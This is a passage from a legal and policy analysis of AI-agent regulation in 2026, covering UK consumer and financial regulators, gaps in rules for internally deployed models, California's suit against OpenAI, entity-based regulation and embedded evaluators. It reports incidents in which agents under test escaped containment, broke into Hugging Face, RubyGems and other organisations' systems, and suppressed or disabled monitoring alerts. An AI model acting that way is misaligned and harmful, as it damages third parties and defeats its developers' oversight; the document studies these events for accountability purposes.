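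The ICO had taken the same position on 8 October. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had already persuaded ten large developers to change how they handle personal data, or to promise to. It also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) applied existing expectations on accountability, user choice and proportionate data use to online advertising, including cases where agents act for consumers.

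CMA (2026), published on 24 November, the day Meta launched Muse in Britain, makes the argument most fully. Consumer law requires businesses to treat people fairly, not mislead them, and use fair terms, however a product works. An agent's supplier will always know far more than its customers about the product's limits, so it must understand the risks and act on them. It must give customers the right information when they sign up and while they use the agent, including the consequences of granting it more access or autonomy, and make the agent easy to control. The terms must match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

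These duties had some effect without a new statute. Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch and, after talks, changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not describe the changes, and talks were continuing. Still, a supplier would be taking a legal risk in Britain if it advertised effortless travel booking while its terms made the customer responsible for every wrong ticket.

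Technology companies also favour building on existing law. In a submission to the regulators, CCIA (2025), a trade association, asked them to clarify the law using established principles where possible and to avoid "artificial distinctions between fast-evolving technologies". Its members would benefit if no new duties followed, but its argument has merit, because a statute that defined "personal agent" in 2026 could become outdated as quickly as one that defined "chat service".

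The approach depends on companies talking to regulators before they launch. On 16 November DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers to set out what the four regulators expect of firms bringing agents to market. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes an acknowledgement that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore also points out that no senior figure in the British government has said how public services will treat agents that act for citizens. An agent's mistake in a benefit claim could be much harder to put right than buying the wrong ticket.

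### What the regulators leave open

The regulators are firm that someone is responsible, but less definite about who. In October the ICO asked for evidence on agents under six themes. These include security, the logging of agents' actions, and who counts as the "controller" (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and it carries most of the duties. When a customer sets a goal, a supplier's agent chooses how to meet it and an airline's agent responds, one or more of several parties could be the controller. The ICO will use the evidence to help write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

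The forum had been more open about these difficulties in the spring. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published in March, was explicitly a discussion paper, not policy. In an April blog post, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), the forum said that agents were outpacing existing oversight frameworks and making liability, consent and user control less clear. The October statement is compatible with this, since a law can apply to an agent before anyone knows how to comply with it, but its emphasis is noticeably different.

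Banks and travel companies want more than a reminder that the law applies to agents. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, told the forum that it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents in several areas, particularly liability. After a DRCF roundtable, a Skyscanner executive said that well-defined frameworks for delegation would give businesses the confidence to move faster.

### Responsibility in the Mills Review

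Mills supports the regulators' general position and gives the most detailed account of where it is hard to apply. The review drew on 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime, under which named executives must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. Mills finds that the regime works well while AI assists or advises a person, but becomes harder to apply when people merely approve an agent's actions, and harder still when they only observe them. A bank executive would remain accountable for an agent making thousands of small decisions a day, but might be unable to show meaningful control over them.

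The Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, has a similar weakness. Mills warns that one-off consent may not be enough when an agent acts continuously, and that customers may lose money before they know anything has happened. The review proposes guidance on what counts as reasonable steps and valid consent. Reed and colleagues are more pessimistic. They quote the review's warning about a gap between an AI's decisions and any identifiable responsible person, and suggest that it may become unworkable to hold people responsible on the basis that they can foresee and control an agent's risks. Which view proves right depends largely on whether tools for testing and monitoring agents improve as fast as the agents do.

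The review's most serious concern is the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what the FCA regulates. The FCA regulates activities, so a technology company needs permission to give regulated financial advice, just as a bank does. But a general-purpose assistant can steer someone towards a pension or a loan without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. About 26% of consumers in the review's research trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months of July 2026. The review also suggested giving the FCA new powers, including direct ones under digital markets and consumer law, but these decisions belong to the FCA's board and the government.

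In October the FCA said it planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A month later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Some agents may need authorisation at launch, and others may come within the rules as they evolve, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. On 30 November it added examples of good and poor practice, and O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA thinks agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Payment law does not yet require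 anyone to offer such limits, though a clear limit on travel dates would have saved the Lisbon traveller $900.

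## Models used and tested inside the developer, 2025 to 2026

An agent that works only inside the company that built it may leave records with that company alone, whereas an agent that buys a customer the wrong ticket leaves records with the airline, the bank and the customer. Legal duties that begin at release never apply to the internal agent, no matter how capable it is or how much access it has.

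Legal researchers described this problem in 2025, mostly as a question of how to word the rules. In 2026, agents that several leading developers were testing got into other organisations' computers, and lawyers had to work out which laws covered models that no customer could buy.

### A model without a launch date

Suppose a developer in San Francisco, with offices in New York and Dublin, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and decides not to sell it. In January its engineers start using the model to write code. In February they give it access to the company's files and fine-tune it on those files every night. By March the model still hasn't been launched, but it is starting small training runs for its successor and accepting tasks from other AI systems.

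A rule triggered by release does not apply yet, because the developer has not placed the model on the EU market or sold access to it in the United States. But the March version is far more powerful within the company than the January version was.

Developers increasingly have internal models more advanced than those they have released. In November 2026, the California Attorney General alleged in a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the models OpenAI was developing were "drastically more advanced" than anything on the market. Axios reported the same month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

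Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it also delays, perhaps permanently, the duties that begin at release. Rules triggered by release therefore become less likely to apply as a model becomes more worrying. For this reason, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

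### Three gaps in four frameworks

Kwon and Casper examined how four frameworks treat internal deployment: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found gaps in scope, the timing of assessments and what regulators can find out. Their analysis gives roughly these results when applied to the San Francisco model.

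| Framework | Does internal use count? | When must the developer reassess? | What do regulators receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, once the model is part of a working system | When capabilities change materially, in the developer's own judgment | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | On the developer's own criteria, with summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential summaries of risk assessments |
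| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | On the developer's own criteria, with quarterly summaries | The same summaries, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | The developer is covered, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company | No clear point, since the bill treats deployment as a single event | Code, training data and model weights, if officials ask |

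The EU AI Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", such as the engineers' coding tool. But for general-purpose models, it refers only to placing them on the market. Under a recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since internal models usually need tools and connections to do real work, Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most of them.

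That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because recitals are not binding. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, although it adds that models with systemic risk should always be covered. Another exemption applies to systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company could not use it for a model that speeds up commercial development, but no court has ruled on this.

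California and New York addressed internal use directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the San Francisco developer would not have to publish a transparency report. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, however, it must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively", so the developer could choose January, February or March as the start of extensive use, or argue that extensive use has not begun.

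The federal bill has a different weakness. It requires developers to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and forbids them to deploy a model without complying. But it defines "deploy" as giving someone access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban has little effect on a company that never gives such access.

The timing gap arises because the model changes every night. The European code of practice handles this better than a fixed date would, since it lists new tools and more inference compute as reasons to update a model's risk report. But the duty to reassess begins only when the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier case for the model's safety. A developer that considers each night's training separately may never reach that point, even if two months of training have produced a very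 different model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let developers decide which changes are substantial. The regular summaries these laws require at least force some review, though SB 53 lets a developer propose an interval longer than three months if it is "reasonable".

The information gap is the most serious, because it makes the others hard to detect. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need to know a model's training compute and uses to establish that the law covers it, but can't demand this information until they have established that it does. The federal bill would give officials the deepest access but no reliable way to learn whom to ask. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register and to renew every two years, which identifies the companies but not the models they use. California has no register, but it protects safety staff who report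 dangers, which New York's law does not.

Neither state checks whether a developer's summaries are accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, predicted that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In Europe, a company must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market, so the AI Office would mostly see company policy and any serious accidents for the San Francisco model.

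### New York's amendments and possible repairs

New York amended the RAISE Act after Kwon and Casper finished their analysis. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules, which it could perhaps use to define "extensive" internal use.

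The amendments also weakened the law. They cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a developer would pay at most $1 million the first time it broke the law and $3 million each time after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, with revenue just above $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

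Kwon and Casper set out several ways to close the gaps without choosing between them. Legal duties could begin when a model does work that the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The San Francisco model would meet at least one of these tests by February, whatever the developer called it, but regulators would still depend on the developer's account of what the model does. A cap on total inference compute would be easier to check. Like Caputo's similar proposal, though, it would reflect how much a model is used better than how dangerous it is.

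The simplest and most persuasive suggestion is to require the same safeguards for a model that a company uses itself as the law already requires for a comparable model that it sells. This would remove the legal advantage of keeping a model in-house, though regulators would still need another way to learn that the model exists.

### Tests that reached other organisations

In the best-known incidents of 2026, the agents were taking tests rather than doing the company's work, which places the incidents one step before internal deployment as Kwon and Casper define it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that an AI system under evaluation had left its test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted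 it.

Other cases then came to light. OpenAI agents had already hijacked the coding platform RubyGems and a German wiki in May to share test answers, according to an MIT Technology Review account summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incidents only after outside researchers had found them. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face attack and found that its model Claude had entered three organisations' systems. *Media Monitor* put the number of incidents at four by late September. Google said on 18 September that its model Gemini had accessed three companies' systems. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, also lists Meta among the companies with such incidents.

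The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI had different causes. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that in some of Anthropic's tests, the instructions told the model that everything around it was a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to real systems. The model therefore had some reason to treat what it found as part of the exercise. OpenAI's problem seems to have been broader. According to the state, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure does not show how many of those incidents were serious.

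### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 was in force in July, and it applies to a developer's models whether or not anyone can buy them. It gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
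- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

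No one appears to have suffered physical injury in the Hugging Face attack, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI could not easily argue that it had designed the test to provoke deception. But breaking into another company is not the same as deceiving one's own developer, and the statute does not define how much extra risk is "material". The developer makes the first judgment on both points.

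MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIエージェント暴走は誰の責任？* concludes that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the attack. A disclosure from October fits SB 53's deception clause better than the attack does. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found agents in internal use that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report about this, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

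California's legislators foresaw this kind of conduct, and their definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But they set the reporting threshold by the amount of harm, which is a poor proxy for what an incident shows about a developer's safeguards. An attack that does little damage may show the same failure of containment as one that shuts down a hospital, and it is much better to learn of the failure before it causes serious harm.

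The harm requirement came partly from lobbying and negotiation over the bill. The California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers may have wanted to spare developers from reporting every odd test result, and with more than 80 losses of control at one company, a state office could receive a lot of reports. But a category for attacks on outsiders would have produced only a handful.

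New York's law would not have helped, even if it had been in force. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the text reproduced by IRMI requires them to state whether an incident involved internal use. But these rules apply only to incidents that must be reported, and *Media Monitor* describes the same high threshold in New York, California and Illinois.

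Other parts of SB 53 may still have applied. A large developer must comply with its published safety framework and must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. These duties apply even if a model has not been released or caused harm, and an attorney general could enforce them if a company's testing fell short of what it had promised.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and were still calling for further safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of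 AI safeguards and regulations*).

SB 53's update process does not cover this problem. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident". The drafters expected the definitions of models and companies to go out of date sooner than the definition of an incident.

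### The European dispute over unreleased models

The European Commission says the AI Act already covers models in testing. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about the RubyGems incident. This implies that the Commission considers an accident during testing reportable, a position that goes much further than the American state laws.

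The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, supports that reading. As Kwon and Casper explain, its incident reporting covers serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases the model. A breach doesn't have to cause deaths or a billion-dollar loss to be reportable.

Legal experts are less sure about the Act itself. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before either event. This exclusion does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition fits poorly with an agent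 that was supposed to stay in a closed environment.

The Commission's statement about the whole lifecycle settles when the duties begin for a model that will be placed on the market, but not whether they apply to a model that is never released. The Act defines a "provider" as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. If OpenAI had abandoned its experimental model after the July attack, it could argue that it had never been that model's provider. The Commission could answer that the Act was meant to cover the risks of models with systemic risk from the outset, and that any other reading would reward companies whose accidents happen before release. A court might well accept this argument, but none has yet considered the question.

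Enforcement is a separate difficulty. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. These are remedies for a product that customers have, and a recall has no effect on a model that has never left the developer's servers. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify the safeguards they can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

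Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. The powers he lists include accessing models, having them independently evaluated and requiring safeguards. The Commission has started with one of its milder tools, sending more than 30 developers formal requests for information about security, outside testing and monitoring. The reporting duty applied to OpenAI in May, but the Commission could not impose fines until August.

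### A break-in that nobody intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking law that platforms can invoke against shopping agents, applies to any technology, whether or not it has been released. Its difficulty is that hacking law, as Sokhansanj (2026) puts it in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, assumes that a human intended the break-in.

Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. A criminal who sends an agent to rob a company knows those facts. But at OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody appears to have told the agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI's staff did not know about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

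Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read "like a criminal indictment". The missing element is state of mind. A court can ask what an employee knew and intended, and can often hold the company responsible for it, but courts have no settled way to do that with software.

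Lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors could get around this. Leonard Bailey, who formerly headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring such a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, and that after several incidents a developer knows what its agents can do. That argument would be strong in a negligence case but is weaker in a criminal one, because the hacking law requires intentional access, and a developer who knows that agents sometimes escape knows only that there is a risk.

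Some commentators have cited the precedent of Robert Morris, a student whose experimental program disabled much of the early internet in 1988. Morris had not meant to do so much damage, but a jury convicted him. The appeals court upheld the conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. Unlike Morris, who wrote his program to enter other people's computers, OpenAI designed its test to keep the agents contained.

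In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in Amazon's case against Perplexity that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the hacking law. It also rejected the injunction Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, which seems to weaken the idea that such agents need separate permission from a platform. Techdirt considers it harder to decide *which* person does the accessing. With a shopping agent, it could be the customer or the company that supplies the agent. In a developer's own test there is no customer, so the developer can hardly blame anyone else, but prosecutors would still have to show intent.

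According to Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubts that an amendment would necessarily help, since laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could instead impose a duty to take reasonable care to contain any software that can attack other systems. This would depend less on what companies call their products in 2026, but it would turn a law against deliberate intruders into something closer to a safety regulation.

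### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint's title page cites two general laws: California's unfair-competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and an 1872 section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers the community at large, such as a polluted river, and the state can ask a court to order its removal.

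California alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it was failing to follow its own policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet and leaves them to pay for their own protection. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and then missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He is asking the court to impose penalties, order OpenAI to change its practices and make it surrender any profits from them.

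OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

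As of early December, the case was pending, with no ruling reported. California's claims about OpenAI's conduct are therefore allegations, although OpenAI itself announced the attack on Hugging Face.

### General law as a fallback

The suit shows why general law is attractive when technology changes. California does not have to prove that OpenAI released its model, used a certain amount of compute or caused a billion dollars of damage. It is suing under laws on unfair practices and nuisance, the same two kinds of law that the Florida Attorney General used against OpenAI in June in a case about ChatGPT and children. Such laws can therefore at least support a lawsuit over either a chat product or an unreleased agent, and no AI statute examined here covers both as well.

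Internal testing also makes it easy to identify a defendant, since one company built the model, ran it and chose the test. Lopez (2026) accepts this in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* but argues that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner. That limit matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. Tucker quotes him as saying the owner is responsible even if they never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone. The traditional legal rule on wild animals is stricter and makes the keeper liable even if the cage was locked. Courts do not appear to have extended that rule to AI, but the comparison shows how civil law can assign responsibility without the intent that the hacking law requires.

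The most obvious drawback is delay. Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the suit, about as long as METR's time horizon takes to double at its recent pace. A group of state attorneys general had demanded answers from OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the company as having "released" the experimental model, which shows how readily even OpenAI's critics think in terms of a product launch. A trial could take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced these models many times.

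General law also does little to reveal incidents. The attorney general can issue subpoenas only after learning of something to investigate, and California complains that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A reporting duty with a lower threshold would have given officials those details without a lawsuit. Victims' lawsuits may not reveal incidents either, as Hugging Face has decided not to sue.

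Both of California's legal theories are also uncertain. A deception claim depends on what a company has promised, so it is harder to bring against a developer that says little about its safety practices. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, which gives the attorney general specific promises to enforce. Nuisance claims over modern products have had mixed results. A California appeals court largely upheld one against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioids in 2021. Both cases involved products that had been sold, unlike a model used only inside its developer.

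If California wins, the judge's order will bind OpenAI but not Anthropic, Google or Meta, which have had similar incidents. OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out is a poor defence, since other companies' failures do not excuse its own, but a better argument for a testing rule that covers every developer. Without such a rule, a judge would have to write detailed safety requirements for one company, using evidence about models it no longer uses, while its competitors wait to see whether those requirements will apply to them.

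## Regulating the company instead of the product, 2025 to 2026

If California wins its suit, a judge will oversee how one company trains and tests its models. A legislature could put every large developer under similar oversight in advance, whether or not it has released anything. Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published in July 2025. Ball finished the paper before joining the White House's science office.

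Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of some feature of the company, such as how much it spends on research, regardless of which model it has trained or what customers do with that model.

### Why models and uses make poor targets

Much of the case against model-based rules concerns the weaknesses of training compute as a threshold, which reasoning models had already exposed. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another problem, which measuring compute more accurately would not solve. A model above a compute threshold could invent a more efficient design. Its developer could then use that design to train a second model below the threshold, and the second model could help design a third. Legislators would have to decide whether the later models inherit the first one's legal status, and whether the answer changes if human engineers did half the work.

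A law could instead name the dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them. Much of what the public knows about these abilities comes from developers' own tests.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method from a careless developer, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be dangerous together, such as a capable agent that knows nothing about making pathogens and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Both could pass under a law that required testing each model separately.

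Rules on how AI is used place duties on people who usually can't see inside the model. If training has left a model inclined to deceive, a bank that buys it probably won't notice. Such rules can also cover a vast number of harmless activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a small business, which they acknowledge the bill exempted, but their argument applies equally to a larger one.

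### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research counts if it foreseeably aims at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and legislators could count computing costs alone or add a test based on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and expect these companies and their budgets to change much more slowly than their models.

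The $1 billion trigger is high enough to cover about fourteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP, which cost about $70 million each at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. A frugal developer could therefore train a model above California's threshold and spend well under $1 billion. The definition also makes assumptions about technology, because it covers only research into broadly capable models. A company that built only biology models would be exempt, however dangerous they were.

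The duties could range from publishing information about risky activities to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. In between, a law could require a written plan for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some meaningful transparency requirements are warranted, but they take no position on the stricter duties and say they may disagree with each other about the details.

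They are more specific about how disclosure could work. At regular intervals, a company would report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies found in models it was training, storing or deploying, along with its tests and precautions. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called that decision a release, an update or a new training method. This would suit the San Francisco developer whose internal model changes every night, because nobody would have to decide when it became a new model. But the developer would still usually be the first to judge what counts as "major".

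The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces. It leaves many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, to laws that already forbid them.

### Leicht on product rules

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht reaches a similar conclusion by criticizing product regulation. Under product rules, regulators judge a technology by the harm it does in a particular field. But the knowledge and skill at explaining that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to criminals, so a regulator can't remove one use and keep the other. Leicht expects every affected group to demand its own restriction and hardly anyone to defend the benefits that would be lost.

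Leicht overstates the difference from other products. Medicines regulators approve drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough, and American courts often weigh a product's usefulness against its dangers when judging its design. However, regulators can weigh a drug's harm against its known purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

The argument about autonomy is stronger. Product law tends to hold the maker responsible for harm when a product is used as advertised, and the user responsible for misuse. An agent with vague instructions, or one that many people share, may do something that neither maker nor user intended. Leicht also points to harms that build up across many products, such as the possible effect of smartphones on teenagers' mental health, which no single phone or app release could explain. Product rules also miss models that developers keep in-house.

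Leicht would instead aim policy at the inputs to AI, including the companies that build it and whoever controls the data and computing power. This would mean accepting "some preventable near-future harms", such as scams and lost jobs. The traveller whose agent bought the wrong ticket to Lisbon would still have to rely on payment and consumer law.

### The bank examiner as a model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and contrast both with drug companies. A pill does not normally become more dangerous because of what the company does after making it, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank serves its customers continuously, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe service risky. An AI service used by hundreds of millions of people is closer to a bank, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and the developer has to keep watching for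 them.

Bank supervisors therefore examine the whole firm, including its management and controls, and keep resident examiners at the largest banks. But the conduits grew under such supervisors, who for years required no capital against short-term guarantees. Regulating the company helps keep risks inside the regulatory perimeter, but supervisors must still measure those risks properly.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

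Two developers have adopted a voluntary version of bank supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the banking precedent when he committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access. Outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, which could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development.

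On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of the arrangements, using the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the Apollo statements that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

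| Team | Size or length | What it may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
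| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected safety tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the set categories it described in October. METR could say that evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence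 had more than one plausible interpretation.

The most important restriction on Transluce's work at OpenAI is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will study at least one such model and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only results for released models. The pilot therefore adds to oversight of internal deployment without making it much more visible to the public. Transluce is not accepting payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

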